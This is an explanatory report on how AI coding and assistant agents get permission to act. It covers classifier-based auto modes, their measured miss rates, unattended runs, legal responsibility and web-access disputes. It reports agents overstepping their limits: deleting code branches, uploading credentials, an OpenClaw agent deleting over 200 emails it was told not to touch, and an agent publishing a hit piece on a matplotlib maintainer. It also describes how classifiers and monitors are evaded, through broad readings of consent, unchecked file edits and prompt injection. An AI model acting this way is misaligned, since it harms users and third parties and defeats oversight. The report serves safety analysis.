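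Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had flagged for review. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the classifier.

This comparison covers only flagged sessions, so nobody can tell which mode is safer overall without knowing what share of each mode's sessions was flagged. If, hypothetically, the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, the overall rates of serious harm would be 0.063% and 0.072%, making the classifier slightly worse. People also choose their mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious.

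### How the classifier judges authority

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, found that the only alternative to frequent prompts is often an automatic reviewer that users have little control over. Claude Code's version, auto mode, came out in March 2026. Anthropic designed it mainly to stop *overeager* actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized.

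Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of code. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter a production database. In an example adapted from the log, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, which may belong to someone else. The invoice assistant could likewise confuse two suppliers with similar names.

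Overeager actions aren't rare when a task invites them. *SNARE* (2026) tested four coding agents and five models with harmless requests designed to elicit such actions, and about one in five requests did. Claude Code's rate in the test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) rose from 0% to 17.1% when the sentence saying what the agent was authorized to do was removed, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

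Auto mode handles a proposed call in this order:

1. If the call only reads or searches files, or if a narrow rule written by the user allows it, it goes ahead. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
2. If the call edits a file inside the project, it also goes ahead, since the user can review the change later.
3. Most other calls go to the classifier, including shell commands, connector calls and requests to start a subagent. It first gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
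4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks at the call again and reasons about it before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier calls, because they may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent if something looks like a prompt injection.

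This protection limits what the classifier can check. If the owner writes "pay the overdue bill" and the assistant proposes paying invoice 1182, the classifier can't tell whether the model got that number from the inbox or made it up.

Under its instructions, the classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. The classifier blocks an unauthorized call only if the call also matches one of more than 20 default rules about dangerous actions, such as destroying data or sending it outside the company.

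### What the classifier misses

In March, Anthropic reported how the classifier did on three sets of calls:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions from staff sessions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% figure matters most to an owner worried about overeager actions, but it comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%.

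In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's history. Similarly, if the owner tells the invoice assistant to "get us up to date with our suppliers", a classifier might treat that as permission for a $9,000 payment. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

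Anthropic also said in March that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". This is consistent with the August study, because that study compared the classifier with people who mostly weren't reading carefully. In August, the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Out of every 10,000 actions in one internal snapshot, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. The agent found another way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of a possible 720. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions in tests.

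Outside researchers have found much higher error rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, and auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope. This was partly because the agent often edited files inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check, but the classifier also missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions it did check. An invoice assistant that kept its supplier list in the project folder could therefore change a bank account number without the classifier checking the edit.

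Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the requests were so different. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same requests to test newer versions of three products. They then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again:

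| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed: original request / limits stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request / limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% / 8% | 42% / 2% |
| Codex | 92% / 20–26% | 10% / 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% / 20% | 29% / 2% |

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke. In one example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the classifier had no access to that rule. Asking the user has a real advantage here, because a user who reads the prompt knows what they meant.

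Stating the limits also improved what the agents proposed, before any check ran. When the three agents repeated all 128 jobs with the limits included, none proposed an out-of-scope action. But those limits were complete because they came from the answer key. An owner writing limits for the invoice assistant will probably forget something, such as what to do with a duplicate bill.

Some errors remained because Codex's reviewer weighs authority against risk, so it can approve an action it rates as poorly authorized if the damage seems limited. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, tended to identify the danger but misjudge consent.

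A stronger model isn't a simple fix either. With stronger models from the same companies, the Codex and Qwen reviewers did no better under the original requests. Claude Code's classifier, running on Claude Opus 5.5, missed one of 24 out-of-scope actions, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. The classifier also blocked 134 of 224 authorized actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

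In a prompt-injection test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier adds. The developer Simon Willison, who had predicted a major coding-agent security disaster that year (Willison, 2026), asked for more independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got a different attack to work in most of a small number of attempts.

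A classifier can also interpret the request correctly and still fail to predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine cleanup command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project's files define what "clean" means. The paper's system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a model what changed. If the model rejects the changes, the system restores the earlier state.

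When Wu and colleagues hid harmful behavior inside ordinary tools, their system let harm through in 7.8% of tasks, compared with at least 35% for each of six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, though it ran with a different classifier model from the one Anthropic uses. A trial run would suit the assistant's filing, since the software can put a file back, but not a payment, which the software can't reverse once it has reached the bank.

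### When no user wrote the message

A classifier that relies on the user's messages has a problem when another agent, a timer or an email starts the run. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as judges of 4,897 tool calls by agents looking for security flaws. Seven of the eight caught almost none of the out-of-scope calls when they saw only a general policy and the proposed call. When the judges also saw the user's request, they caught between 60% and 94%.

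With subagents, the classifier has a message to read, but a model wrote it. When the invoice assistant tells the payments agent to pay a bill, the instruction appears where a user's message normally appears, so the payment looks fully authorized.

Auto mode is designed to catch this earlier. When the first agent hands over a job, the classifier checks the handover while it still has the real user's request, and it can block the job. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, but can then only add a warning to the results, which can't stop a payment that has already been made.

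The same difficulty can arise whenever software puts someone else's words in the user's message, as Cline did when it pasted strangers' issue titles into its agent's prompt. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction to make it was in the user's message. Allowing the call is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, but not if it came from an email.

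The software could label each message with its real source, so that the classifier gives a stranger's email no authority. The label has to come from the scheduler or the email system rather than the agent. *Approve What, Exactly?* found that an agent's own account of where a call came from isn't a reliable reason to skip approval.

The owner wrote the instruction for a timed run, but perhaps months ago and without seeing tonight's bills. The owner can at least include the kind of limits that Yang and colleagues tested. "Pay bills from suppliers on this list, up to $500 each, if they match an order" gives a classifier much more to check a payment against than "sort out the invoices".

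### Watching instead of approving

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study published in February, suggests that many users move in this direction. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises to over 40% as they gain experience. Meanwhile, the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. (Anthropic's "turn" here lasts from when the model starts working until it stops.)

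Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show that the interruptions catch the dangerous actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns.

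Users also interrupted the agent mostly for reasons unrelated to danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had enough help. An interruption can prevent a mistake in any of these cases, but the 9% doesn't measure how often users caught mistakes.

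The groups may differ in other ways too. Someone who has used Claude Code for hundreds of sessions may have been more comfortable with agents from the start. The study also covers only interactive sessions from before auto mode existed, so it can't show how closely people watch when they know a classifier is checking the calls.

Watching is easiest when the work is short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people will watch for that long. Watching also works only for actions that take time or that the user can undo.

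### What is left at 2 a.m.

An overnight run loses every safeguard that needs the owner's attention before the call goes through:

| Safeguard | With the owner at the keyboard | At 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Stops a bad call if the owner reads it | Nobody answers, so the software refuses the call or never asks |
| Interrupting the agent | Works if the owner notices in time | Gone, unless the owner happens to be awake and watching |
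| A question from the agent | The owner can answer it | Gets no answer before morning |
| Action classifier | Compares the call with what the owner has just asked | Remains if the product uses one, but it has an old instruction to go by |
| Limit on repeated blocks | Hands the decision to the owner | Ends the run |
| Fixed limits, such as a blocked tool or a spending cap | Work | Work just as well |

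The way an owner sets up a run determines which of these they get. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. Runs that a script starts with *claude -p* still begin in manual mode, so the software refuses calls that no rule allows. Routines, however, go ahead without prompts. An owner could therefore schedule the same job as a script or a routine and get very different protection.

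A developer can also turn off almost all checks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that unattended runs should use this setting only inside an isolated environment, such as a container. Even with this setting, Claude Code refuses a few calls, such as deleting certain critical folders. A container protects the rest of the computer but not the accounts the agent can log in to, so an agent with access to the firm's bank account can still empty it.

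If the owner uses auto mode in an unattended run, the assistant usually finds another way to continue after a false block. If it makes 50 ordinary calls a night, each with an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 18% of nights will include at least one false block.

Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocked calls in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if there is nobody to ask. Codex has a similar limit, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the software also tells the agent not to look for a way around a refusal. Ending the run makes sense when an agent keeps trying to do something forbidden, but it can leave a job half finished. If the assistant has paid a bill and the run ends before it marks the invoice as paid, the next night's run may pay the bill again. To prevent that, the assistant's software should check the bank's record of payments before sending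 a new one.

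## Who answers when something goes wrong

Suppose the assistant pays a $900 bill twice, and the supplier goes out of business before anyone notices. In a one-person firm, the owner typed the commands, wrote the saved instructions and connected the bank account, so the loss probably stays with the owner. In a larger firm, an employee might have asked about the inbox, a bookkeeper written the nightly instruction, and a director given the assistant the bank login. The company that developed the model also played a part, as did any outsider whose email set off the run.

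A reasonable way to divide responsibility among the parties involved is by what each could have known and prevented, though the law sometimes divides it differently.

| | Typed command | Model's own choice after a question | Nightly run | Run started by an email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the keyboard | Knew the bill and could have checked it | Didn't expect a payment, and could stop it only if the software asked or they were watching | Nobody there | Nobody there |
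| Author of the saved instruction | Usually not involved | Could have left payments out of any standing permission | Knew the usual bills and could have set limits | The same, and knew that strangers could start a run |
| Firm | Chose which accounts the assistant could reach | Could have required approval for payments | Could have had someone review the results | Could have kept payments out of these runs |
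| Model's developer | Could have measured how often the model misreads commands | Could have measured how often it goes too far | The same, without knowing about this firm's bills | Could have measured how often planted text works |
| Outsider | Could have sent a false bill | Could have sent a false bill or planted text | The same, but couldn't pick the hour | The same, and could pick the hour |

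When nobody is at the keyboard, most of the chances to prevent a mistake come during setup, so more responsibility falls on the firm and the person who wrote the instruction. That person may have left by the time something goes wrong. If a bookkeeper wrote the instruction in March and resigned in May, the firm should answer for a bad payment in June, because it kept the job running without anyone in charge of it.

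An outsider who plants a false instruction is most to blame but often impossible to find. Blaming the outsider also doesn't excuse the firm. In the Cline case, a stranger may have used the agent to steal a token, but Cline had let strangers start the agent.

When an agent causes harm, it is better for the firm running it to compensate the injured party first and then recover some of the money from the developer if the model was at fault. Holding the firm responsible for everything the agent does would be simpler. An injured party would know whom to approach, and nobody could escape by blaming the model. But the firm can't inspect or retrain the model, and the developer would have less reason to fix a fault if its customers always paid for it. Recovering money from the developer depends on the contract between them, and a small firm is unlikely to have negotiated that right.

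### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that an OpenClaw agent had been deleting her inbox as she watched. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200.

Yue's instruction started the job, but the deletions were model-initiated, and she had expressly ruled them out. In the screenshot Willison describes, the agent labels one command the "nuclear option", meant to trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, but she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

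The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that the software compressed the earlier conversation to save space and lost her instruction. If so, the model no longer received the rule she thought was in force. That is a good reason to enforce such a rule outside the conversation, for instance by giving the agent a login that can read email but not delete it.

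Yue accepted the blame. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* shows a reader asking whether she had done it intentionally, and PC Gamer attributes the deletion to a "rookie error". The agent also apologized and promised it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. But the promise is only more text in the conversation, so the software could compress it too.

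Other sources place the blame elsewhere. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) calls the incident a malfunction. Fortune (2026) discusses it under the heading of "accountability laundering", a term for using a machine to hide the responsibility of the people behind it.

Yue was probably too hard on herself. She could have limited the agent's access, but she had tested it for weeks and given it a clear instruction. If her explanation is right, OpenClaw's developers were better placed to prevent the failure, because the same thing could happen to anyone with a large inbox. The developers could have protected the user's restrictions from compression, or provided a stop button that worked from a phone.

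### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Yue's agent harmed the person who was running it. In the other incident that month, an agent harmed a stranger.

An account called *crabby-rathbun* submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh described the post as an attempt "to damage my reputation" (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026).

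The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to the copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. That protected the operator's privacy but made it harder for any company to notice a problem.

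The operator said the agent scheduled its own reminders to check GitHub for replies, so it probably found Shambaugh's refusal during a scheduled run. The model then chose to write about him. The operator also said that nobody told the agent to attack him and nobody read the post before it was published. But the agent's standing instructions were to have strong opinions and not back down. Although they didn't mention Shambaugh, they made a hostile reply to a refusal more likely.

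No outsider can confirm that the model acted alone. 404 Media points out that people exaggerate what such agents do by themselves, and that much of the activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents, clearly came from humans. An operator who had ordered the attack would also have a good reason to deny it. But the operator bears some responsibility either way, whether for ordering the post or for giving a combative agent a blog and letting it publish without review.

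Shambaugh may have set off the attack by refusing the code, but he bears no responsibility for it. He was doing ordinary maintenance work, had no reason to expect the attack, and couldn't have prevented it or stopped the agent afterwards. GitHub could have suspended the agent's account and taken down the blog, which it hosted, but only the operator could easily shut down the agent. The operator left it running for six days after the post and didn't explain why.

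Shambaugh got an explanation, but because the operator stayed anonymous, he couldn't easily hold anyone to account. He could hold Ars Technica to account for its coverage of the incident, which attributed quotes to him that he had never written. When he asked for a correction in a follow-up post, the site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. Ars Technica had to correct the record whether a reporter or a model had invented the quotes, because it had published them under its own name.

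### Contracts that nobody reviewed

US contract law dealt with unattended software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted in some form. It defines an *electronic agent* as, roughly, a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A person can also form a contract by interacting with one.

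If the invoice assistant orders toner from a supplier's online shop at 2 a.m., the owner can't cancel the contract just because they were asleep. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The dispute is then over whether the order counts as the owner's.

An owner who set up the assistant is usually responsible for what it does. Under the official comments to the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The comments also allow for programs that might one day act autonomously, and leave courts room to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

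Responsibility is less clear if a stranger's email tricks the assistant into ordering 500 toner cartridges. The order came from the owner's software and account, and the supplier may have had no reason to doubt it. The owner could argue that the stranger was the real source of the order. The law requires courts to consider the circumstances, so the credentials and logs would be important evidence.

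One part of the law does depend on whether a person made the mistake. Suppose the owner means to order 10 cartridges from a shop's automated system but types 100, and the system provides no chance to prevent or correct the error. The owner may be able to undo the order if they report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed and don't benefit from them. This rule covers an individual's own error in dealing with someone else's program, so it doesn't clearly apply if the assistant makes the same mistake. The owner would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake or the shop's returns policy.

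### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes oversight duties based on what a system is for. It uses the term *high-risk* for systems with uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some kinds of policing. The invoice assistant probably isn't high-risk, but if the owner also has it rank the job applications that arrive in the same inbox, that use probably is.

Under Article 14, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the circumstances, those people must be able to:

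- understand what the system can and can't do
- watch for problems, including their own tendency to trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The organization using the system also has duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

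All of these duties apply whether a recruiter types a command, the model takes a step on its own or a timer starts the run. How an action starts still affects what counts as enough oversight, because the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so the firm could probably rank applications overnight if someone reviewed the list before sending rejections. If the assistant sent the rejections at 2 a.m., it would be much harder to show that anyone could have overridden them in time.

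None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

### Pages fetched at a user's request

Unlike the oversight duties, some companies' rules for visiting websites depend on who started the action. Many sites have a file called *robots.txt* listing the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. The file can't block crawlers, so it works only if the companies running them choose to follow it.

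OpenAI and Google publish separate policies for visits that a user requested. Can AI See It, a service for monitoring bots, quotes Perplexity's policy, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports Anthropic's:

| Company | What fetches the page? | Does it follow *robots.txt*? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply", because a user initiated the action |
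| Google | User-triggered fetchers, including Google-Agent | Generally not, because a user requested the fetch |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally not, for the same reason |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes, as do the company's other two bots |

Google's category covers very different kinds of request. The fetcher for NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, retrieves individual addresses that users have provided. Google-Agent navigates the web and performs actions for a user, so the model may choose many of the pages it visits. Google gives the same reason for ignoring *robots.txt* in both cases.

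Scheduled runs are also hard to classify. OpenAI says it doesn't use ChatGPT-User to crawl the web automatically. But if a user has ChatGPT check five news sites every morning, those visits are both automatic and at the user's request. The policy doesn't specify how OpenAI treats them.

The exception affects many sites that have tried to opt out. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites whose *robots.txt* named it, according to TollBit data reported by Search Engine Journal. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass. The figure therefore shows the effect of OpenAI's policy in practice and does not show that OpenAI broke a promise.

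Site owners have responded by blocking the visits. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, now sorts AI bots into Search, Training and Agent, and defines Agent traffic as "automated activity acting in real time on a person's behalf" (Cloudflare, 2026). Since 15 September 2026, sites new to Cloudflare block Training and Agent bots by default on pages with ads, as the company announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026). According to The Decoder, the reasoning is that ads show a site wants human visitors. This applies even when a user requested the visit, because an agent that summarizes the page won't buy the advertised product.

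This works only if Cloudflare can recognize the agent. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of repeatedly changing how its crawlers identified themselves and which networks they came from. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Whether an agent has to identify itself is also central to Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have told Amazon when the agent was active and let Amazon block it. In October 2025, Kaba (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently".

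Amazon sued the next month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. On 4 August, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. The opinion by Judge Milan Smith, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), describes how the Assistant works:

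1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The browser on the user's computer loads the page from Amazon.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site, and the Assistant follows them in the user's browser.

The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. Perplexity argued that its servers never contacted Amazon's and that the Assistant had no intent apart from the user's. Amazon replied that the Assistant acted autonomously and that Perplexity's servers directed it, so the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's.

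The panel decided Amazon was unlikely to win on this point, reasoning that the user accessed Amazon's computers and the Assistant was a tool that helped. Smith noted that the law is mainly criminal, so courts should resolve real ambiguity against liability. Amazon's reading could also have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the decision right on both the law and the technology.

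Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable. Power had caused messages to go out through Facebook with users' consent, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had then assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. That reading is fair, but it suggests the outcome could depend on small differences in how a company builds its agent. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, as some agent companies do, its argument would be much weaker.

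The panel kept its ruling narrow. It didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, such as for negligence, or whether different evidence might show that Perplexity itself gained access. It also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September, so the August ruling stands. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint relying on contract law on 21 September. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Since the ruling applies only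 to the evidence the judges had, a different account of what those servers do could matter a great deal.

Amazon had just started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon compares agents like Muse to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part.

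### When the model chose the page

There is a good argument for letting people send software to any page they could visit themselves. Nobody expects a web browser to obey *robots.txt*, and a site that could veto its visitors' software might also ban ad blockers or screen readers. If the owner pastes in the address of a supplier's price list and asks for a summary, the assistant does much the same job as a browser.

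The argument is weaker when the owner asks "which printer should we buy?" and the model opens 20 pages. The owner set the goal but may never learn which sites the model visited. The company that runs the agent can have software check each site's rules before every visit, which the owner has no practical way to do. The owner's request shows only that someone wanted an answer, so the company should be responsible for the choice of pages.

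A fair rule would count opening an address the user supplied as the user's visit, and require the company to follow the site's rules for any page the model picks. Anthropic's policy is stricter, which suggests the rule is workable. Some answers would be worse under this rule because many useful sites would opt out, but a user who wanted one of those pages could still supply its address.

The same division would be fairer to shoppers. If the user counts as the one accessing Amazon, the user may also be the one breaking its terms. Someone who asks for the cheapest kettle could then lose their Amazon account because the model chose to shop there, while the company that built the agent and decided not to label it avoids liability under the hacking law. Users should be responsible for sending an agent to a shop they knew had banned it, but not for a shop the model chose without their knowledge.

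Labeling agents would help here, because Amazon could turn the agent away before it bought anything, and the user would find out why. But companies that label their agents also make them easier to block, and Amazon, which launched its own AI agents in 2025, has a commercial reason to block rivals.
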